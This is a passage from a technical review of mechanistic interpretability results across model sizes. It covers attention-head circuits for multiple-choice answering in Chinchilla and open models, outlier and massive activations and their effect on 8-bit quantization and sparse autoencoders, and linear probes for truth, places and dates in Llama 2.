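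*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) found a looser match between larger models. In Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, a few heads carried nearly all of the effect when the model had to match items by their relation instead of by the objects in them. The same was true of five more models from three families, and the strongest head was always in the second half of the network. When the researchers zeroed the three strongest heads in the 26B model, its accuracy on direct answers fell to chance, but it still got every answer right if it could reason in text first. Larger models that can write out their reasoning may therefore not need a circuit that a small model always needs.

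A text-only study suggests that Qwen circuits don't always depend on one or two heads, though its task and method differ from Venkatesh's. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, makes models switch to that answer. The paper identifies "reader" heads that mostly attend to the suggested letter. In Qwen-14B, the effect was "much more spread out" than in the other models, and no head qualified as a reader.

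These comparisons all assume that each task has one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote several versions of each task, for example with two or three people in the sentence, found a circuit for each version, and checked whether it also worked on the others. For the indirect-object task, both circuits worked on each other's versions in only 3 of 21 pairs. Only one of the two circuits did in 14 pairs, and neither did in 4.

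They also found a single circuit in Llama using a dataset that mixed addition with remembering which object is in which box. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a circuit contains only one mechanism. This applies to the 80% criterion that Tigges and colleagues used, although their path-patching checks make the problem less serious for the indirect-object task.

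*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that the opposite mistake is also possible, because circuits found on different inputs can look specialised when the underlying mechanism is the same. It tested five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Rai and colleagues found one task without this problem, completing a repeated sequence, which is the standard test of induction. Circuits for this task worked in both directions in all nine pairs and in all three models.

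## Multiple-choice answering in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. At the time, most circuit research used models about the size of GPT-2 Small. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads. The standard methods worked at this size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represent.

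### A task that smaller Chinchilla models can't do

The questions came from MMLU. Each prompt lists four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to identify the right answer and then match it to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step.

They scored three sizes of Chinchilla on the letter and, separately, on the text of the right answer. Guessing gives 25%.

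| Parameters | Accuracy on the letter | Accuracy on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model seems to have a little of the knowledge but no way to use it to choose a letter. A second test, which required no knowledge, asked which of four options corresponds to a given word fragment, such as "concent", where one option was the same fragment. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

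The researchers therefore couldn't have studied this circuit in a smaller Chinchilla. But they suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a small network. Later results support this. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a similar test, in which the prompt states that corn is yellow and asks for the letter next to "yellow". The accuracy of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of about 652,000. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored well above chance on both this test and MMLU.

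### Narrowing 5,200 components down to 45

The final score of each letter is a sum of contributions from every head and MLP, as long as the last rescaling step stays fixed at its value from the original run. Logit attribution uses this to measure all 5,200 components in a single run. If a component writes the vector f at the last token, then

contribution to a letter = (W's row for that letter) · f / s

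net effect = contribution to the right letter − average contribution to the four letters

where W is the matrix that turns vectors into vocabulary scores and s is the size of the final residual stream (its root mean square). Suppose A is right and a head adds 0.9 to A, 0.2 to B, 0.1 to C and nothing to D. The average is 0.3, so the net effect is 0.6. A component that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero, because it only makes the model answer with some letter.

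The analysis takes little memory because only the last token matters. At the dimensions of Llama 70B, the separate outputs of every head and MLP take 85 MB for one token.

Lieberum and colleagues averaged the net effects over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. That total leaves out components that lowered the right letter's score, so the 45 components do not account for 80% of the model's final preference for that letter.

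Logit attribution ignores how later layers use a component's output, so Lieberum and colleagues also patched each of the 45 components from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and measured how much the score of the first prompt's correct letter changed. These total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect and a large total one. When the correct answer was B, patching almost any of the components lowered B's score. They could not explain this, but suspected that other components compensate for a patch, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small.

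Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the accuracy of an ordinary run on the first prompt. However, the patched activations came from a run in which earlier components had already determined the answer, so the test shows only that these 45 components are enough to carry the answer to the output, not that they are enough to determine it. The count of 45 therefore can't be used to extend the trend in circuit size from Pythia, where the circuits had to start from the input.

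### From the answer's text to its letter

The researchers sorted the 32 heads by where each one attends from the last token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, since attention to a very short vector moves little information.

| Type of head | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The label of the right answer |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed label, whichever answer is right |
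| Uniform | All four labels about equally |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The head types overlap. The amplification heads may strengthen information that is already present, but this is a guess. Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialised. Each helps a lot when one or two particular letters are right, but has little effect or even does harm when the answer is another letter.

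The correct-letter heads come closest to a general method for choosing an answer. They include head 62 in layer 40, which has the largest direct effect of any head. But each label comes before its answer, and attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "B" can't contain anything about the text of answer B, and the information about which answer to choose must come from somewhere else.

Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find heads in layers 19, 24 and 26 that affect the queries of the correct-letter heads. These heads, which they call content gatherers, attend from the last token to the end of the right answer's text and write to the last token. Head 18 in layer 24 is the most important of them, which explains its large total effect. Many MLPs, mostly after layer 15, strengthen the information at each label about which letter it is. A correct-letter head that attends to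 the label can then copy the letter to the output.

Lieberum and colleagues did not find out how the content gatherers select the right answer's text, so their account of the early part of this chain is incomplete. The chain may also have exceptions, since the vector at "C" could contain information about answers A and B, and some heads might compute part of the choice from the labels themselves.

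### Compressing the correct-letter heads to three dimensions

Next, the researchers tried to work out what the correct-letter heads match when they compare the last token's query q with the key k at each label. They collected both for 1,024 prompts and split each vector into its average and a remainder, written δ:

q · k = q_avg · k_avg + δq · k_avg + q_avg · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same for every label, so they can't favour any one label. The third term could, but in practice only the last term distinguished the right answer.

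They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation in the remainders of the queries and keys, and 80–90% of the variation in the values. On the standard questions, patching in attention computed from only three directions had the same measured effect as patching in attention computed from the full queries and keys.

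In these three dimensions, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each label. Queries from prompts where B is the correct answer point towards the B cluster, but they are more scattered than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the scatter reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

Four cluster centres that average to zero always fit in three dimensions, so finding only three is not very surprising. The stronger evidence is that the queries and keys share the same three dimensions, and that the rest of their variation doesn't affect the choice.

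### Replacing the labels

The three directions could encode a label's place in the list, the particular letter, or the label's position in the text. The patching results count against position in the text, because the patch worked even though the two prompts had different lengths, which put their labels at different positions.

To separate the other two possibilities, the researchers changed the prompts but kept the directions they had found with A to D.

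| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recovered a third to half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chinchilla did poorly even without patching, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

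With random capitals, the remainders of the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Length matters because attention weights depend on the exponential of the match between query and key. If the right label's match is normally 4 points higher than another label's, the right label gets about 55 times as much weight. If both remainders shrink by half, the difference falls to 1 point and the right label gets only 2.7 times as much weight.

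The heads therefore seem to use both a general feature for "Nth item in a list" and something specific to the usual letters. When the labels were numbers, an informal check suggested that the heads barely attended to them, although the information they would have copied was intact.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe a correct-letter head as a short program. The program reads each label's place in the list, gets the right answer's place from the last token, and raises the score of the label whose place matches. It describes the head's behaviour well on ordinary questions, but it wrongly implies that the head should work equally well with any labels. It also gives no reliable prediction for a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. The researchers call their results mixed for this reason. They could locate the components in a 70B model and trace much of the information passing between them,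 but could not say exactly what the heads respond to, even on a task they had chosen for its simplicity.

### Size or task

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, said in an informal summary that nothing fundamental broke at this scale, though the infrastructure was painful and the manual analysis took many months. He guessed that such circuits are messy at every size, so researchers can study the problem in smaller models.

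The Chinchilla results can't test this guess, because no smaller model in the family can do the task. Wiegreffe and colleagues' results for smaller open models provide some support. They labelled the answers Q, Z, R and X and decoded the last token's vector at each layer. In Olmo 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the letters A to D gained probability first, and the right label replaced them only at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters therefore depend on the usual letters, which suggests that the dependence comes more from the training data than from size.

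Olmo also seems to separate an answer's position from its label. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between prompts with the right answer in different positions, the answer changed at layer 24. When they kept the position the same and changed the labels from letters to numbers, it changed at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position. This fits the "Nth item" feature in Chinchilla, although Olmo can handle numbers and Chinchilla mostly can't.

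Labels also matter in models that take images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified heads that copy the label of an answer, and found that accuracy was higher with label sets that these heads attended to more decisively.

### Multiple-choice heads in open models

In the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, one to three middle layers determined the answer, mostly through attention. In Olmo, a single head accounted for the effect at layer 24. In later layers, one to four of the 32 heads noticeably raised the score of any answer letter. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally, unlike the specialised MLPs in Chinchilla. But this result averages over questions with different correct letters, which could hide MLPs that each favour one letter.

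Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, provide the only direct comparison of models below and above 7 billion parameters. They looked for heads whose query at the last token best matches the key at the line break after the right answer, leaving out the part of the calculation that depends on position. They found such heads in 24 open models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each dataset, they picked the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table compares that head's answers with the whole model's output for the base versions of Llama 3.1, with no worked examples in the prompt.

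| Dataset | 8B, model's output | 8B, best head | 70B, model's output | 70B, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.2% | 64.0% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| HaluDialogue (dialogue) | 51.5% | 56.1% | 18.9% | 68.7% |

At both sizes, a single head can contain a better answer than the model gives. In the 8B model, setting the output of all such heads to zero reduced accuracy to near chance, while removing the same number of random heads did not. The accuracy figures alone don't show that the 70B model also depends on these heads.

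In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested which attention heads four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters use to choose an answer. They took questions that a model answered correctly until a misleading argument made it switch, then restored each head's activation, one head at a time, to its value from the run without the argument. In Llama 3 8B, restoring head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only where the head attends, not what it copies, raised it by 42 points. Sun and colleagues call such heads decision heads. These heads also ranked among the top three in each model on a separate test, in which the prompt added real evidence for an answer and no persuasion, so their role is not limited to misleading arguments.

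### Where the mechanisms differ

Decision heads mostly attend to the line break after an answer, not to its label. Sun and colleagues therefore consider them closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads. But decision heads and content gatherers are at quite different depths.

| Model | Layers with these heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 19, 24 and 26 of 80 | 24–33% |
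| Llama 3 8B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29 of 48 | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24 of 36 | 67% |

A researcher who used the four smaller models to predict where Chinchilla's content gatherers are would search around layers 43 to 53 and miss all three.

The algorithm may also differ. The line break comes after both the label and the text of an answer, so its vector can encode both. In the four smaller models, this vector already encodes which of the four options the line break belongs to, and the decision head copies that information to the last token. Lieberum and colleagues had expected something similar in Chinchilla, where the label's identity would move to the answer's text and later heads would read it there, but they rejected the idea because the heads that wrote the letter to the output attended to the labels. The smaller models may still look up the label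 in a later step, and Olmo's change at layer 29 would be consistent with this, but Sun and colleagues focused on the earlier choice.

A tetrahedron appears in both studies, but in different parts of the computation. In Chinchilla, it describes the queries and keys that determine which label a head attends to. In the smaller models, it describes what the decision head copies, while a single direction in the keys largely determines which option the head attends to. Any four well-separated options can form a tetrahedron, so the shared shape is weak evidence that the models use the same mechanism.

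The best-supported similarity is that a few heads in the middle of the network, or somewhat earlier, read the end of the chosen answer and pass the choice on. This pattern appears in several model families and, at least as a readable signal, in open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence for label-reading heads is less consistent. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the label position worked well in some models but not others. There are no matching tests in the open models for the MLPs that strengthen each label's identity, or for the change inside the correct-letter heads when random letters replace the usual ones.

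None of these studies traced the whole chain at two sizes within one model family. Chinchilla's parameters are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the original analysis. Llama 3.1 would allow a better comparison, since its 8B and 70B versions can both do the task.

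## Outlier activations and a reported threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

The best-known claim that a model's internals change abruptly near 7 billion parameters comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022), a paper on saving memory by running large models with weights and activations in 8 bits. Simple methods worked on models of a few billion parameters but failed on larger ones. *LLM.int8()* traced the failure to extreme values in a few entries of the activation vectors, and reported that these outliers spread to every layer and most tokens at around 6.7 billion parameters.

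### How the outliers were counted

Dettmers and colleagues examined the vectors that enter the attention and MLP steps. They counted a dimension (one of the d entries of the vector) as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Values in other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5.

They chose 6 because keeping every dimension above that level in 16 bits was enough to prevent the damage from 8-bit storage. They set the other two limits so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier. Fixed limits like these can make a gradual change look sudden. If a dimension grows from 5.9 to 6.1 in many layers at once, it goes from being counted in none of those layers to being counted in all of them.

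At 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers occupied only six dimensions. Setting outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

### A jump between two model families

The threshold rests on ten models: four versions of GPT-2, five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software, and EleutherAI's GPT-J.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
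|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

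The share of affected layers jumps from 62% in GPT-J to 100% in a fairseq model, but the two models come from different developers. Within the fairseq family, the jump to 100% happens between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the 2.7B model was less affected than the 1.3B model. These data can't establish a threshold at 6.7 billion.

Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the results against perplexity instead of size. The spread of outliers then looked like a smooth exponential curve, and they concluded that size is only one of several factors. The fairseq 1.3B model supports this, because it is slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2 but predicts text better and has twice as many outlier dimensions. The number of outlier dimensions also never falls as perplexity improves. The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker for the share of layers with outliers, which still rises from 62% to 100%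 as perplexity improves from 13.8 to 13.3.

### What one large value does to 8-bit storage

A common way to store numbers in 8 bits is to rescale them so that the largest becomes 127, then round each to a whole number. If the largest value is 3.5, the available levels are 0.03 apart. If one value is 60, they are 0.47 apart, and only 15 levels fall between −3.5 and 3.5. Giving each token its own scale doesn't help when the same dimension is extreme at nearly every token.

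LLM.int8() keeps the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8. This restored the 13B model's perplexity to 12.45, the same as at full precision. Without the 16-bit outlier dimensions, 8-bit storage with separate scales raised the perplexity of the fairseq models by 40% at 125M, 6% at 1.3B, 4% at 2.7B, 6% at 6.7B and 32% at 13B. Apart from the smallest model, serious damage appeared only at 13B, which is larger than the size at which outliers spread to every layer.

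Researchers who save activations in 8 bits to reduce disk space face the same problem. The file may reproduce the few extreme values well but lose much of the detail in the other values.

### Models of the same size trained differently

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained their own models to test whether size was the cause. They kept the architecture fixed at 6 billion parameters, changed a few training settings, and measured how much 8-bit weights and activations lowered the average score on eight tasks.

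The score fell less with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It fell by 1.36% with a decay of 0.001 and by 0.09% with a decay of 0.1. Limiting the size of the gradients eliminated the drop at the lower decay. With a decay of 0.01, the score fell by 1.73% for a model trained in fp16 but did not fall for the same model trained in bf16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

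They then used the best settings to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to completion. The 52B model averaged 77.31% before conversion to 8 bits and 77.39% after. OPT-66B, a model of similar size, lost about 42% on a smaller set of tasks. None of the Cohere models had any outlier dimensions as Dettmers and colleagues define them.

A 52B model without outliers shows that size alone doesn't produce them. The experiments provide less evidence about what does. Even the worst 6B variant lost less than 2%, so no tested setting reproduced OPT's collapse. The variants also lost different amounts, although none had outliers under the original definition. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the magnitude limit to 4.2, the fp16 variant with a decay of 0.01 had six outlier dimensions and the other 6B variants still had none. Counting outliers in other ways showed no clear relation to the size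 of the loss.

Architecture, which they did not test, may also matter. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports an experiment at 7 billion parameters, a size chosen partly because of the threshold claimed near it. A modified layer design kept kurtosis, a measure of how much a few dimensions dominate, below 10 throughout training, and the model predicted text as well as one with the standard design.

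### Massive activations at single tokens

A second kind of extreme value appears at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream and called an activation massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. The largest in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. No layer of the model had more than four massive activations, and they occurred in two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

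Massive activations differ from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues counted. When Sun and colleagues applied the earlier definition to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which contained a massive activation. The reported threshold therefore doesn't apply to massive activations, which also occur in GPT-2. Later work sometimes treats the two as the same. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) credits Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations. It also cites Ahmadian and colleagues for the claim that massive activations grow with scale, although their paper argued that model size is not the cause of outliers.

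Massive activations work like constants. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their mean values changed almost nothing. A researcher who zeroes a whole vector at the first token could easily mistake the loss of this constant for the loss of information about the text.

The size of outlier activations varies far more between model families than within them. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same texts through 27 models, and the table gives some of the largest activations they found.

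| Model | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 696,320 |

The maximum activation grows with model size in most families, but it does not jump near 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5. The two Qwen3 models have almost the same number of parameters, but their maximum activations differ 23-fold. The one with the lower maximum is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Chen and colleagues had only two such pairs and warn that training differences could also explain the gap.

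The largest number that fp16 can hold is 65,504, so a program that saves the Gemma activation in fp16 stores infinity. The bf16 format also uses two bytes per number, but it can hold a value this large.

### How training produces them

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head, and every later token can attend to the first one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations to one layer, from which the residual stream carries them to later layers. This is consistent with LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2.

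McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, explain their size as a balance between growth and weight decay. In a model with 51 million parameters, they varied the decay strength λ and found

peak magnitude ∝ λ^(−1/2)

so four times as much decay halves the peak. The direct push from the gradients was too weak to maintain the large dimensions against decay. AdamW, a variant of Adam, divides each gradient by a running measure of its past size, which turns a small but steady gradient into a much larger update. After this step, the push was strong enough.

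This account agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues about the direction of weight decay's effect, though the two groups measured different things. It might also explain some of the variation between model families. But McClendon and colleagues tested the causal claims only at 51 million parameters. In the Pythia models, which they could only observe, the gap between the largest and the median activation grew with model size up to 6.9 billion parameters.

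The affected dimensions also depend on chance. Three copies of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting values, had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. A list of dimensions to exclude from an analysis therefore doesn't apply even to a retrained copy of the same model.

Sun and colleagues prevented massive activations from forming by giving the attention heads extra learned keys and values to serve as the constant. McClendon and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4B model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers by replacing the Adam optimizer. Both methods require training a new model, so researchers who study existing models have to correct for the extreme values in their analysis.

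### Distorted similarity scores and dictionaries

Extreme values can make unrelated activations look alike. For example, if two vectors with 4,096 entries both have 200 as their first entry and every other entry is randomly 1 or −1, their cosine similarity is about 0.91, even though the other entries are unrelated. Without the large entry, it would be close to zero. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in real models, a few dimensions dominated the similarity between any two tokens.

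Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B. In most of them, massive activations caused over 90% of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce that direction almost perfectly and score well while missing much of the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then approximately

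share missed elsewhere = share missed overall / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the main direction accounts for 97% of the variance (w = 0.97). The SAE missed 0.4% of the total variance, which is about 13% of the variance outside that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

The features that seem most important can also be specific to one training run. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, then looked for the top 50 in SAEs trained from other random starting values. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with 27 of 50 random features. Each SAE had divided the dominant direction among a different set of features.

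Leaving out the first token, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma Scope, helps in some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also leaves the SAE untrained on first tokens, where Goodfire's low-precision SAEs had their largest errors. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top features then recurred, and the error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen.

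No size separates the affected models from the others. With ordinary training, about 10% of the top features recurred in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 87% in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B. But size can still matter within a family. The figure was 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 38% for the 70B version. Ahmadian and colleagues showed that 6.7 billion parameters is not a general limit, but in the fairseq models the damage from 8-bit storage fell from 40% at 125M to 4% at 2.7B, then rose to 32% at 13B. An engineer who had tested only the models up to 2.7B would have had no warning of that rise.

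## Linear directions and hidden reasoning steps tested up to 70 billion parameters

Probes and steering vectors need only one activation vector per text, so they have been easier to test at 70 billion parameters than circuits or dictionaries. Three studies from October 2023 examined how models represent true and false statements, places and dates, and simple tasks such as translation. All three included the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, each of which Meta trained on two trillion tokens. Comparing these versions isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers, although only the 70B version shares keys and values between attention heads.

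A probe can score higher on a larger model without the model having a better representation. Llama 2's width is 4,096 at 7B and 8,192 at 70B, so a linear probe on the larger model has twice as many weights to fit. If a researcher gave random labels to 10,000 texts, a probe with 8,192 weights could almost always separate them perfectly in training, while one with 4,096 almost never could. Testing on new texts exposes this memorisation, because the probe would score about 50%. It doesn't show whether a probe relies on something correlated with the label, and wider vectors may contain more such correlated features.

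### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a single direction that separates true from false statements across topics. They used simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and added "not" in some versions. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop because patching had shown that activations around the end of a statement affect whether the model labels it true.

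Plots of the activations looked different at each size. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger than" statements was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both "larger than" and "smaller than".

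Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, every type of probe trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly. One type simply uses the direction

average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

This difference in means has no weights to optimise, so extra width gives it less room to memorise. It did worse than the other probes at 7B but about as well in the larger models, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from fitting more weights.

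To check whether the probes were detecting plausible text instead of truth, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets because of negation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, but that ending makes the statement false.

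They then tested whether the models use these directions. The prompt asked the model to label a statement about Spanish vocabulary TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers added the direction to the activations of false statements. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect is

(D after the change − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements.

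| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Number comparisons, difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Number comparisons, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

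At 13B, the result depended heavily on how the researchers found the direction. At 70B, every direction trained on truth had a large effect, although making false statements seem true was harder than making true ones seem false.

The last row complicates this, because at 70B the direction for likely text made false statements seem true about as well as most of the truth directions did. In the Spanish statements, truth and the probability the model assigns to the text correlate at 0.95, so this test can't separate them well. Running it on negated statements would have been more informative.

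The best position to record from may also change with model size. In the 7B and 13B models, information about the whole statement collected at the full stop. In the 70B model, this happened for cities but not for Spanish vocabulary, so a researcher who copied the recording position from a smaller model could miss the information. The evidence that truth becomes easier to read in larger models covers all three sizes, but the table of interventions omits the 7B model, so the evidence about whether models use this information compares only 13B with 70B.

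### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through Llama 2. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each and trained linear probes to predict its latitude and longitude or its date. The largest dataset has 39,585 places. Saving the residual stream for all of them at all 80 layers of the 70B model takes 52 GB at 2 bytes per number, which is less than saving the separate head and MLP outputs for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

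The table gives R², the share of variation that the probes explain on new examples, at 60% of each model's depth.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
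| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, at a relative depth that was fairly stable across model sizes. Accuracy doesn't depend only on size. Probes did much worse on the Pythia models, although the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, nearly as many as the smallest Llama. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that training data explains the gap, since Pythia was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

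In control experiments, probes with an extra layer of 256 neurons scored about the same as linear ones, so the information is available in linear form. Probes restricted to the few directions in which the activations vary most could still put many places and dates in roughly the right order, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, but asking directly for the location or date made little difference.

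A probe could also appear to find a map in a model that only has a separate feature for each country. The probe could learn where each country is and place every city at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a whole country, state, decade or other block missing, then tested them on the missing block. For each item tested, they measured how often the predictions for other items fell closer to the right answer than the item's own prediction did. Random predictions would give 0.5, and lower is better.

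| Dataset and missing block | 7B, block included | 7B, block missing | 70B, block included | 70B, block missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States, state | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City, borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
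| Headlines, year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When the block was missing, the 70B model kept its advantage for dates but nearly lost it for American places (0.188 against 0.192). Much of the improvement on the ordinary test may therefore come from state-specific information that the probe has to learn in training, not from a more accurate map of the country. The probes tended to place missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark regard as weak evidence for a map.

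They tested only the 7B model to see whether it uses this representation. One neuron in layer 19 tracked the release dates of artworks. When they fixed its value while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. Setting the neuron to zero in ordinary text mostly worsened predictions of titles that followed information about a release, so the neuron does more than supply dates. These experiments don't show whether the 70B model uses its more accurate representation in the same way.

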